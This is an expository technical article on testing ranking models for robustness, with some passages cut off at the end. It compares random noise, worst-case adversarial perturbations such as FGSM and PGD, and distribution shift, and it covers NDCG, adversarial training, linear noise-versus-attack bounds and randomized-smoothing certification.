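# Adversarial Robustness, Random Noise and Distribution Shift in Ranking Models

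## Ranking models and the three ways of testing their robustness

A ranking model scores each item in a set and sorts the items by score. Search engines use ranking models to order web pages, shops use them to order products, and streaming services use them to order films. In *Distributionally robust learning-to-rank under the Wasserstein metric*, Sotudian, Chen and Paschalidis (2023) use them in medicine, to rank medical documents for a query and to rank drugs by the predicted response of a cancer cell line.

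Changes to the input, even small ones, can reorder a ranking model's results, as when a seller rewrites a product description or a company takes a model trained on American web pages to another country. Robustness is the ability to rank well despite such changes. Researchers test it with random noise, with the most harmful change an adversary can find within a size limit, or with data from a different source than the training data. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another.

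### From features to an order

For each pair of a query and a document, engineers compute a feature vector, a list of numbers describing the pair. *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* (Chapelle and Chang, 2011) describes data from Yahoo's search engine, with about 36,000 queries, 883,000 documents and 700 features. The features include how well the query's words match the document, how many links point to the document, how often users click on it and how old it is. Professional editors graded each document from 0 (bad) to 4 (perfect).

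A scoring function $f$ turns the feature vector $x_i$ of item $i$ into a score $s_i = f(x_i)$. The simplest is a weighted sum, $f(x) = w^\top x$. *Perceptron-like Algorithms and Generalization Bounds for Learning to Rank* (2014) stacks the feature vectors of a query's items as the rows of a matrix $X$, so that $s = Xw$ gives all the scores. Neural networks and ensembles of decision trees replace the weighted sum with a more complicated function, but the items are still sorted by score. If item $i$ ranks above item $j$, their order flips when a change in the scores reduces the gap $s_i - s_j$ by more than its original size.

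Learning to rank means training $f$ so that sorting by score puts the most relevant items first. Pointwise training fits each item's score to its grade, independently of the other items. Pairwise training penalises the model unless the better of two items with different grades scores clearly higher. RankNet, for example, uses the loss $\log(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)})$ when item $i$ belongs above item $j$. Listwise training computes one loss over all the items for a query.

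The usual measure of the result is NDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, gives the unnormalised version as

$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{i} \frac{2^{l_i}-1}{\log(1+i)},$$

where $l_i$ is the grade of the item in position $i$. Dividing by the highest DCG that any order of the same items could reach gives a number between 0 and 1, and the base of the logarithm cancels. With base 2 and three items of grades 2, 1 and 0, the arithmetic runs as follows.

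| Grades from top to bottom | DCG | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 (ideal) | 3 + 0.631 + 0 = 3.631 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 0 (top two swapped) | 1 + 1.893 + 0 = 2.893 | 0.797 |
| 2, 0, 1 (bottom two swapped) | 3 + 0 + 0.5 = 3.5 | 0.964 |

The swap at the top lowers the score by 0.203 and the swap at the bottom lowers it by 0.036, a ratio of about 5.6. A factor of 2 comes from the grades, since the top pair differs more in relevance than the bottom pair. The remaining factor of 2.8 comes entirely from position.

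NDCG is hard to use directly when training or attacking a model with gradients. Suppose the three scores are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.3. Lowering the top score to 1.01 leaves NDCG at exactly 1, but lowering it to 0.99 drops NDCG to 0.797. Burges, Ragno and Le explain in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* that the derivatives are zero or undefined because the measure depends on the scores only through their sorted order. Gradient methods therefore need a smooth substitute, such as the pairwise loss above.

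### Three tests of one model

Take a trained model $f$. Write $X$ for the features of one query's items, $y$ for their grades, $M(f;X,y)$ for the NDCG of the resulting order, and $P$ for the distribution of the training data. The random-noise test adds a random draw $\eta$ that takes no account of $f$:

$$R_{\text{noise}} = \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\, M(f;X+\eta,y).$$

The adversarial test replaces the draw with the worst choice inside a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$:

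$$R_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)\sim P}\,\min_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon} M(f;X+\Delta,y).$$

The distribution-shift test leaves the items alone and takes them from another distribution $Q$:

$$R_{\text{shift}} = \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)\sim Q}\, M(f;X,y).$$

These definitions come from image classification. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, draw the same contrast between average performance on model-independent changes and worst-case performance on small changes tailored to the classifier. Read literally, their adversarial formula puts the minimum outside the average, so the same perturbation must be used for every input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let the adversary choose a separate perturbation for each input, and $R_{\text{adv}}$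 above follows their definition.

If the noise always stays within the budget, $R_{\text{adv}}$ cannot exceed $R_{\text{noise}}$, since the minimum over a set is never above an average over it. The definitions imply no such relation between $R_{\text{shift}}$, whose formula contains no $\varepsilon$, and either of the other two. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) similarly describes generalisation to other distributions as a more abstract notion than the adversarial problem, which has a proper formal statement.

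### Norms and budgets

A budget has to specify a norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length, the square root of the summed squares. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single feature. Adding 0.01 to each of 700 features gives a perturbation with $\ell_\infty$ norm 0.01 and $\ell_2$ norm about 0.26. Adding 0.26 to only one feature gives about the same $\ell_2$ norm, but an $\ell_\infty$ norm 26 times larger.

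Images have a physical argument for a small $\ell_\infty$ budget. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, note that an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the dynamic range, so a classifier should not respond to smaller changes. Ranking features have no common threshold like this. Chapelle and Chang rescaled each Yahoo feature to the share of examples with a lower value, so raising a feature by 0.05 moves a document past 5% of the examples, which might take one extra link or several thousand. Also, 48 of the features have only two possible values, and changing one of them by 0.01 produces a feature vector that no real document could have. $R_{\text{adv}}$ in feature space can therefore exceed the risk that a real adversary could cause.

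### One-step and multi-step attacks

Nobody can check every perturbation in the budget, so researchers search for a bad one by following the gradient of a loss $L$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

FGSM moves every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. On a ranker with the pairwise loss, this step lowers the score of the item that should rank higher and raises the score of the other item in the pair. For logistic regression, which is linear, FGSM finds the exact worst case in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied it with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ to a logistic regression model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

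On a curved function one step can miss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the aim of the method was speed, and that it does not produce the smallest possible adversarial change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\big).$$

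Here $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no other attack using only gradients will do much better. This evidence comes from image networks, and even there it is not a proof, because a search can miss a harmful change that exists. Performance under any one attack is thus an upper bound on $R_{\text{adv}}$, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. *RobustBench* (2020), a standardised benchmark, uses an ensemble of attacks for this reason.

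### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem,

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $S$ for the allowed perturbations. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice the algorithm runs PGD on each batch of examples against the current model, updates the parameters on the perturbed batch, and repeats, so the attacks change as the model does. For a ranker, $x$ becomes the list $X$ and $L$ a ranking loss.

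Adversarial training works, within limits. Goodfellow and colleagues cut a digit classifier's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by training against FGSM. Under the strongest attacks Mądry and colleagues tried, their best networks kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A low adversarial loss guarantees resistance to the perturbations in $S$, but not necessarily to others.

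### How ranking differs from classification

An image classifier labels each picture independently, whereas a ranker places each item relative to the others. A perturbation that raises every score by the same amount therefore leaves the ranking unchanged, however large it is. A perturbation can alter the ranking only by changing the differences between scores.

It also matters how many items the adversary controls. A seller may be able to edit one product page, while someone who corrupts a database may be able to change them all. With a linear model and two competing items, an adversary who can push one down and the other up needs to change each only half as much as an adversary who can change just one. The definition of a ranker's budget should therefore specify whether it applies per item or to the whole list, and which items it covers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Neural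 Information Retrieval*, describe another setup, common in work on text search, in which the adversary adds new documents to the collection, generally up to about 10% of its original size.

The three-item list shows that position also matters. Liu and colleagues define robustness over only the top $K$ results because users seldom look further. Counting flipped pairs is a poor substitute for NDCG, because swapping two irrelevant documents leaves NDCG unchanged, while a single flip at the top can lower it by a fifth.

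### Three kinds of distribution shift

"Distribution shift" covers any difference between the training data and the data a model is used on, which is too broad to reason about. It is more useful to group the evidence by whether individual items are corrupted, the population is new, or correlations in the training data no longer hold.

A common corruption degrades existing items without regard to the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich apply 15 kinds to photographs, including noise, blur, snow and fog, at five severities each. Every corrupted photograph has a clean original, so one can at least measure how much it has changed. The equivalent in ranking might be a stale click count or a misspelt title.

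New populations or collections bring different items. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts from real applications, distinguishes between domains that are absent from training and known domains whose proportions change. In ranking, Chapelle and Chang describe two datasets that Yahoo released, one from the United States and a smaller one from an Asian country. The two share only 415 of the 700 features, and editors graded 72% of the American documents "fair" or "bad", compared with 62% of the Asian ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural when it relies only on unmodified images, and synthetic when someone alters existing images to test robustness. The shift between the Yahoo datasets is natural in this sense. The Asian documents are not altered versions of American ones, so there is no perturbation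 whose norm one could compare with $\varepsilon$.

A broken correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in training but fails later. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives a toy case in which every training square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue. A model can learn to name shapes by colour, a spurious feature, and will make mistakes once shapes appear in any colour. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) uses probabilities to distinguish a broken correlation from a new population. A new population changes how often an attribute such as colour takes each value, while a broken correlation changes the probability of the label given the attribute. Real shifts can combine the two.

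### Definitions of robustness for rankers, and the two questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?*, define ranking robustness in three parts. Performance variance is the variance of $M$ across queries from the training distribution, which accounts for failures on some queries even when the average is good. Out-of-distribution generalisability ($R_{\text{shift}}$) is the average of $M$ on a new distribution, either new types of query or a new collection of documents. Defensive ability is the average of $M$ after an attack function $a$ has altered the query or the documents. They also compute a drop rate, $(P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{old}})/P_{\text{old}}$, where $P$ is average performance. By these measures, they found neural rankers less robust than older methods in most cases.

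This scheme has no separate category for random noise, and its formula for defensive ability does not require $a$ to be the worst attack available. This affects how to read later work, because $a$ can be a fixed procedure for adding typing errors, which is close to a common corruption, or a search for the most damaging edit. Only the search approximates $R_{\text{adv}}$. A smaller drop rate also does not mean that a ranker produces better lists under attack. A ranker that falls from 0.50 to 0.45 loses 10%, and one that falls from 0.40 to 0.38 loses 5%, but the first still produces better lists.

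These definitions make the two questions precise. The first is whether, among models with similar ordinary performance, those with higher $R_{\text{adv}}$ also have higher $R_{\text{noise}}$ and $R_{\text{shift}}$. Ordinary performance must be similar because, as Taori and colleagues found for image classifiers, apparent gains in robustness often come simply from higher accuracy everywhere. The second question is how a single model's $R_{\text{noise}}$ can stay close to its undisturbed NDCG while its $R_{\text{adv}}$ collapses, when the noise and the attack are the same size.

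A fourth quantity is easy to confuse with these. Attacking the model on the new data gives

$$R_{\text{shift+adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)\sim Q}\,\min_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon} M(f;X+\Delta,y),$$

which is resistance to attack under shift, whereas $R_{\text{shift}}$ is accuracy under shift. The phrase "robustness under distribution shift" fits both. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) keeps resistance to PGD and performance on shifted data apart as two measurements, which is the safer practice. A study that attacks an adversarially trained ranker on a new collection, and finds that it holds up better than an ordinary one, has measured $R_{\text{shift+adv}}$. Whether the same ranker gives users of that collection better results when nobody is attacking remains open.

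## Theory: why random noise misses what an adversary finds

An attack can do far more harm than random noise of the same size even when the score is just a weighted sum of features, where one can calculate both effects exactly.

### The linear case

Suppose item $i$ scores above item $j$ by a gap $g = w^\top x_i - w^\top x_j$, and only the features of item $j$ can change. Adding $\delta$ to them raises the item's score by $w^\top\delta$, and the order flips once the rise exceeds $g$. For a budget in the $\ell_p$ norm, Hölder's inequality gives the largest possible rise:

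$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} w^\top\delta = \varepsilon\|w\|_q, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p}+\tfrac{1}{q}=1.$$

$\|w\|_q$ is the dual norm of the weights. With an $\ell_2$ budget, it is the Euclidean length of $w$, and the adversary reaches the maximum by moving the item along $w$. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it is the sum of the absolute weights, and a single FGSM step reaches the maximum.

If $\delta$ is replaced with noise $\eta$ that has $d$ independent entries, each with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the variances of the $d$ terms in $w^\top\eta$ add up, so $w^\top\eta$ has standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$. The noise vector has length about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so matching the length $\varepsilon$ of an $\ell_2$ attack requires $\sigma = \varepsilon/\sqrt{d}$. Noise of that size typically moves the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2/\sqrt{d}$, which is $\sqrt{d}$ times less than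 the attack does.

A scorer with 400 features, each with weight 0.05, has $\|w\|_2 = 1$. An adversary who raises every feature of the lower item by 0.025 adds 0.00125 to its score per feature, or 0.5 in total. If the 400 changes have random signs instead, most of them cancel, and the score typically changes by $\sqrt{400}=20$ times 0.00125, or 0.025.

With a score gap of 0.5, the numbers for this scorer are as follows.

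| Change to the lower item | $\sigma$ per feature | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, along $w$ | – | 0.5 | closes the gap |
| Gaussian noise of the same length | 0.025 | 0.5 | gap is 20 standard deviations away |
| Gaussian noise that flips the pair in 1% of draws | 0.215 | 4.3 | gap is 2.33 standard deviations away |

A normal variable exceeds its mean by 20 standard deviations with probability about $3\times10^{-89}$, so the noise in the middle row will in practice never flip the pair. The noise has to be 8.6 times as long as the attack to flip the pair in one draw out of a hundred.

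### How the norm and the type of noise matter

The factor of $\sqrt{d}$ holds for $\ell_2$ length and independent noise. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, derive a more general factor for linear classifiers. They draw noise uniformly from an $\ell_p$ ball, scale it up until it changes the label with some small fixed probability, and divide that scale by the size of the smallest successful attack in the same norm. The ratio is $d^{1/p}\|w\|_q/\|w\|_2$, up to constants that depend on the chosen probability.

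For $p=2$ this ratio is $\sqrt{d}$ whatever the weights. For $p=\infty$ it is $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$, which depends on how many features the model uses. If $k$ features carry equal weight and the others carry none, the ratio is $\sqrt{k}$. A ranker with 700 features that relies equally on 25 of them has a ratio of 5 rather than $\sqrt{700} \approx 26$, and one that relies on a single feature has no $\ell_\infty$ gap between noise and attack.

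Depending on the norm that limits the adversary, a noise test can also miss a large difference between two models. Suppose scorer A puts a weight of 1 on one feature, scorer B puts a weight of 0.05 on each of 400 features, and both give a pair of items the same score gap of 0.5. Independent Gaussian noise flips the pair equally often under both scorers, at every $\sigma$. But an adversary with an $\ell_\infty$ budget has to move A's feature by 0.5 and each of B's features by only 0.025, so B is twenty times easier to attack by that measure.

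Real measurement errors are rarely independent, either. If a web crawler misses part of the web, all the features that count links fall together. For Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$, scaled so that the variances sum to 1, Franceschi and colleagues find that the ratio is about $\|w\|_2/\|\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\|_2$. In the 400-feature example, with $\sigma$ still at 0.025, the standard deviation of the score change rises from 0.025 to 0.16 if a common cause accounts for 10% of each feature's noise variance, because the shared part adds up across features as an attack does. The gap is then only 3.1 standard deviations, and about one draw in 1,100 flips the pair.

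Correlation can also hide a weakness, because a model may put weight on a combination of features that hardly varies among real items. Noise that imitates real variation will barely change that combination, but an adversary who can edit the feature vector can change it freely. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts the linear explanation, in which many small changes accumulate, with "boundary-tilting" accounts, which focus on the position and angle of the decision boundary relative to the data. The two are compatible in a linear ranker, where $w$ determines both how the changes add up and the angle of the boundary.

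### Pairs and long lists

So far only the lower item has changed. If the adversary can also push the upper item down, a change of 0.25 to each closes the gap of 0.5. Changing the second item adds less to the effect of random noise, because two independent score changes partly cancel. The standard deviation of their difference is only $\sqrt{2}$ times that of one change, while the adversary's effect doubles. With noise of length 0.25 on each item, $\sigma = 0.0125$ and the gap is 28 standard deviations of that difference, up from 20. The factor is now $\sqrt{800}$ because 800 numbers can change.

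Random noise is more likely to displace the top item when the list is long. Suppose 1,000 rivals are all 0.5 below the top item, and each receives its own noise. The probability that at least one overtakes it is at most 1,000 times the probability for a single rival. For a 1% chance that the top item loses its place, each rival needs a chance of about one in 100,000, which requires $\sigma \approx 0.117$ and a noise length of 2.3. With a single rival, the required length was 4.3. Having 1,000 times as many rivals therefore cuts the required length by slightly less than half, and it is still almost five times the length of the attack.

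An adversary also does more damage than random noise. When noise this weak displaces the top item, usually only one rival has moved above it, and the item's contribution to DCG falls by 37%. An adversary who lowers the top item's score by slightly more than 0.5 drops it below all 1,000 rivals, and its contribution falls by 90%.

### Curved boundaries

Most modern rankers are nonlinear. For a fixed upper item, the feature vectors that give the lower item the same score as the upper one form a surface, and crossing it flips their order. This surface is the decision boundary of a two-class classifier, so results on classifiers also apply to a pair of items.

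Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, study an adversary who may choose the worst change only within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. With $m=d$ this is an ordinary attack, and with $m=1$ it is a step along one random line. They prove that for a linear classifier the shortest successful change has a length of about

$$\sqrt{d/m}\;\|r^*\|_2,$$

where $\|r^*\|_2$ is the distance to the boundary. An adversary does not need much freedom to do well. In the 400-feature example, someone confined to 100 random dimensions needs a change of length 1, and with only 4 dimensions a length of about 5. The same arithmetic applies to a seller who can edit 100 of the 400 equally weighted features.

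For curved boundaries the result needs a condition. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by fitting balls against the boundary from either side. The curvature $\kappa$ is one divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits at the tightest spot. The factor of $\sqrt{d/m}$ survives, with slightly wider constants, if the boundary is smooth and

$$\kappa\,\|r^*\|_2 \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac{m}{d},$$

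where $\zeta_2$ depends on $m$ and on how often one lets the bound fail. For large $m$ it is close to 1. For a single random direction it is enormous. If the bound is to hold with 80% probability at $m=1$ and $d=400$, the balls must have a radius about two million times the distance to the boundary. Even for a perfectly flat boundary, the constants at the same setting allow anything from 0.3 to 33 times $\sqrt{d}$, because a random line can run almost parallel to the boundary. The theorem thus shows how noise robustness grows with dimension, but it does not pin down the number for one draw.

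On four image networks, Fawzi and colleagues compared the length of the shortest successful change in a random subspace with the predicted length, for $m$ from $d$ down to $d/100$. The average ratio of measured to predicted length stayed between 1.00 and 1.10. Because $\kappa$ is hard to estimate in high dimension, they instead drew two-dimensional cross-sections of the boundary and found them nearly flat except where the regions of several classes meet. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* shows both similar cross-sections and highly curved ones, depending on the directions that span the plane.

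Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched around each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs for the nearest error, then for the nearest error at right angles to the first direction, and so on through dozens of directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, which counts against the older idea that adversarial examples are isolated pockets. The result also counts against treating the network as exactly linear, because a linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine boundaries around an image, so the search would find nothing after nine perpendicular directions. The boundaries were more curved within the subspaces spanned by these adversarial directions than within random ones, and adversarial training flattened them.

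A model can perform well under random noise even if it has a large adversarial subspace. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, and a random vector has on average only 1.6% of its squared length in any given 50 of them.

All these measurements come from image networks. The score of a ranker built from decision trees changes in steps, so its boundary is not smooth and the 2016 theorem does not apply. Franceschi and colleagues replace smoothness with the weaker requirement that two parallel planes enclose the boundary near the closest point. A tree ensemble might satisfy this, but someone would have to check.

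### From a noise error rate to a distance

One can also run the linear calculation backwards, from the noise test to the attack. Write $E$ for the error set, meaning all the inputs on which the model is wrong, and $\mu$ for the error rate when noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ surrounds a clean input $x_0$. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, point out that for a linear model

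$$\mathrm{dist}(x_0, E) = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the ranking example, $\sigma = 0.215$ and $\mu = 0.01$ give back the distance of 0.5.

The length of the noise depends on the dimension, even though the formula does not include it. Ford and colleagues take an error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$, which implies an error at distance 0.23. In three dimensions, the typical noise vector has a length of about 0.17, so the nearest error is slightly further away than the typical noisy point. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the typical length is 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error.

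Ford and colleagues compared neural networks with this linear prediction. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, lay close to the prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. PGD can miss nearer errors, so all the measured distances are upper bounds.

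The formula can be far off for individual images. For one photograph of a panda, noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246. An attack targeting that label found one at 0.189, and an attack allowed to produce any wrong label found an error of another class at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for the poodle error.

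Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which assumes nothing about the model. If a set $E$ contains a fraction $\mu < \tfrac12$ of the noisy points, the median distance from a noisy point to $E$ is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, with equality when $E$ is everything on one side of a plane. This is the same expression as before, but here it is an upper limit for every possible model. The limit applies to the median distance from noisy points, so a 1% error rate in noise does not guarantee an error within 0.23 of the clean image.

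The inequality does not imply that, because it bounds the distance to an error from the noisy points, not from the clean point. Suppose a model is right everywhere within 5.71 of $x_0$ and wrong beyond. In 3,072 dimensions with $\sigma = 0.1$, about 1% of noisy points land outside this ball, so the error rate under noise is about 1%. Most noisy points lie within 0.2 of an error, as the inequality requires. But the clean point is 5.71 from the nearest error, so an adversary would need a change 25 times longer than the linear formula predicts. Ford and colleagues' measurements suggest that real networks do not look like this, but the inequality alone does not rule it out.

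*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, draws a similar conclusion about related theorems, which show how quickly small error sets expand on a high-dimensional sphere. It treats these theorems as a warning about geometry, but one that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself, because real data may have much more structure than a uniform sphere.

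### What a passed noise test proves

Suppose a tester draws noise 10,000 times around one list and the order of a given pair never flips. The true flip rate need not be zero. If it is $\mu$, the chance of seeing no flip in $n$ independent draws is $(1-\mu)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of

$$\mu \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

or about 0.0003 for 10,000 draws. Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a small trial has a bad reaction, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends an interval of this kind, which also allows confidence levels other than 95%.

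For a linear scorer and Gaussian noise, that bound implies that no change shorter than $3.43\sigma$ can flip the pair, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.0003) \approx -3.43$. In the 400-feature example, 10,000 clean draws at $\sigma = 0.025$ rule out flips from changes shorter than 0.086, but each noise vector has a length of about 0.5. More draws help very slowly, and even a million would only raise the guarantee from $3.43\sigma$ to $4.53\sigma$. Anyone who has the weights would do better to compute the exact distance, $g/\|w\|_2$.

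For an arbitrary scorer, the same result implies almost nothing about attacks. In many dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise lands in a thin shell around the clean point, so the test rarely samples the space inside the shell. With 400 features and $\sigma = 0.025$, fewer than one draw in 10 million falls within 0.4 of the clean point. A model could reverse the pair at every point between 0.01 and 0.4 away and still be almost certain to pass. Smaller noise would find that fault, but not a narrow region of errors in one direction. Inferring an attack distance from a pass requires an assumption about the shape of the error set.

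How the tester distributes the draws also matters. One draw on each of 10,000 lists bounds the average flip rate across lists, but an average of 0.0003 could still mean that one list in 3,300 flips every time.

### Randomized smoothing

There is a way to get a guarantee from noise without assuming anything about the model, at the price of replacing the model. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier $g$. To classify $x$, one adds Gaussian noise many times, runs $f$ on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If $f$ gives the leading answer with probability at least $p_A > \tfrac12$, then in the two-class case no change shorter than

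$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the answer of $g$.

The proof is based on the worst possible base classifier. Moving the input by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. Of all classifiers that are right on a fraction $p_A$ of the original cloud, a linear one with its boundary perpendicular to $\delta$ loses the most accuracy from this move. Its accuracy on the moved cloud is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < R$. The linear formula, which was only an estimate for a general base model, therefore gives the worst case for the smoothed model.

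This applies to a pair of items when a majority vote over the noisy copies decides which ranks higher. If all 10,000 votes agree, then with 95% confidence no change shorter than $3.43\sigma$ can reverse the majority. This bound is the same as for the linear scorer, but it holds for any base ranker, including the one that reversed the pair everywhere between 0.01 and 0.4. The guarantee covers only the vote. It does not protect a company that runs the noise test and then deploys the base ranker, because the base ranker uses only one copy of the item and may be wrong on it.

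Smoothing lowers accuracy and adds computation. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images against changes of length 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At length 3.0, they certified 12%, and ordinary accuracy fell to 44%. Each certificate took 100,000 draws and 110 seconds. They also had to train the base network on noisy images, since a network trained only on clean images may misclassify the noisy copies.

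Text rankers need a different kind of noise because Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (2022) averages a document's score over random word substitutions and derives a test for whether any lower-ranked document could enter the top $K$. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RobustMask*, object that this method assumes the defender knows the attacker's list of synonyms. They instead mask random words and take a vote over a model's comparisons of document pairs. If an attacker has changed only a few words, most masked copies omit many of them. They certified over 20% of the top ten candidates against changes to up to 30% of a document's content. Both certificates again apply to the smoothed ranker.

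### One problem or two

Ford and colleagues conclude that research on noise and research on attacks address essentially the same problem, because in their view both concern the same set of inputs that the model gets wrong. The error rate under noise measures how much of the space around an input this set fills, while an attack measures how close the set comes to the input. If the boundary is roughly flat, either number predicts the other. They support this with corruption experiments in which adversarial training often helped against noise as well.

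Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue that the distance to the nearest adversarial example is not a valid measure of robustness to errors that occur by chance. They estimate how likely a realistic error is to change a particular prediction, modelling the possible errors separately for each input. Two items can be equally far from their nearest adversarial examples and still run very different risks. One prediction may change if the item's click count drifts, which happens daily, and the other only if the item's publication date changes, which hardly ever happens. Their method uses random sampling and suits only inputs with few dimensions, so their definition of robustness is easier to accept than to apply to a ranker with 700 features.

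With independent Gaussian noise and a linear scorer, the flip rate and the $\ell_2$ attack distance both depend only on $g/\|w\|_2$, so a model that does better on one must do better on the other. This link weakens when the attack budget uses another norm, the noise is correlated, or the decision boundary curves between the attack distance and the much larger noise distance. For example, Ford and colleagues report that an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small attacks but handled noise worse than an ordinary network, which they attribute to its departure from the linear picture.

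Applications also differ in the kind of robustness they need. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the classification version of $R_{\text{noise}}$ "probabilistic robustness" and notes that many applications need only keep the risk of an error below some threshold. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) develops a training method with the same aim, robustness to most perturbations rather than all of them. Robustness to most perturbations may be enough for a shop whose click counts are a few hours out of date. It is not enough when a seller can search for the one edit that works, even if such edits are rare.

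## Theory: which other shifts a worst-case guarantee covers

A worst-case guarantee covers every change within the budget, whether an adversary, a faulty counter or a new market causes it. It covers a distribution shift only to the extent that the shift stays within the budget.

### The containment argument

Suppose each list from the new distribution $Q$ has a partner in the training distribution $P$ with the same correct ranking $y$ and with features that differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The new list is then $X+\Delta$ for some $\Delta$ that the adversary could have chosen, so the ranker does at least as well on it as on the worst choice:

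$$M(f;X+\Delta,y)\ \ge\ \min_{\|\Delta'\|\le\varepsilon} M(f;X+\Delta',y).$$

Averaging over all the pairs gives $R_{\text{shift}}\ge R_{\text{adv}}$.

The pairing has to preserve how often each kind of list occurs. Suppose 90% of training queries come from desktop computers, where a ranker's NDCG under attack is 0.9, and 10% come from phones, where it is 0.5. Then $R_{\text{adv}}$ is 0.86. If the share of queries from phones rises to half, the guaranteed average falls to 0.70, even though no item has changed.

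The inequality gives a lower bound on a model's performance on the new data, but it does not show which of two models will perform better there. A ranker with $R_{\text{adv}}=0.6$ may reach 0.65 on the new data while another with $R_{\text{adv}}=0.5$ reaches 0.75. The bound also requires a proven minimum for $R_{\text{adv}}$, which certification provides. PGD yields only an upper bound on $R_{\text{adv}}$, so good performance under PGD does not establish a lower bound on the new data.

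Small measurement errors fit the argument best. If an out-of-date click counter moves each feature by at most 0.01, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01 covers the error, because the documents and their correct order have not changed.

A 2% change in an exchange rate probably keeps a price feature within the perturbation budget. If a supplier starts reporting prices in cents instead of euros, the values are multiplied by 100, which exceeds any sensible budget even though the correct ranking is unchanged. Chapelle and Chang's percentile features would remove both problems if engineers recomputed the percentiles on the new data, since multiplying by a positive number preserves the order of the values.

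A new user population brings queries and documents that have no originals. One can still search the training data for lists with similar features, but the correct ranking of a similar list may differ for the new users.

The argument fails when the meaning of relevance changes. If people who search for "masks" start to want medical masks instead of costumes, the features can stay the same while the correct order reverses. A ranker that resists every perturbation up to 0.5 will then wrongly keep costumes on top throughout that ball.

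### When random noise stays within the budget

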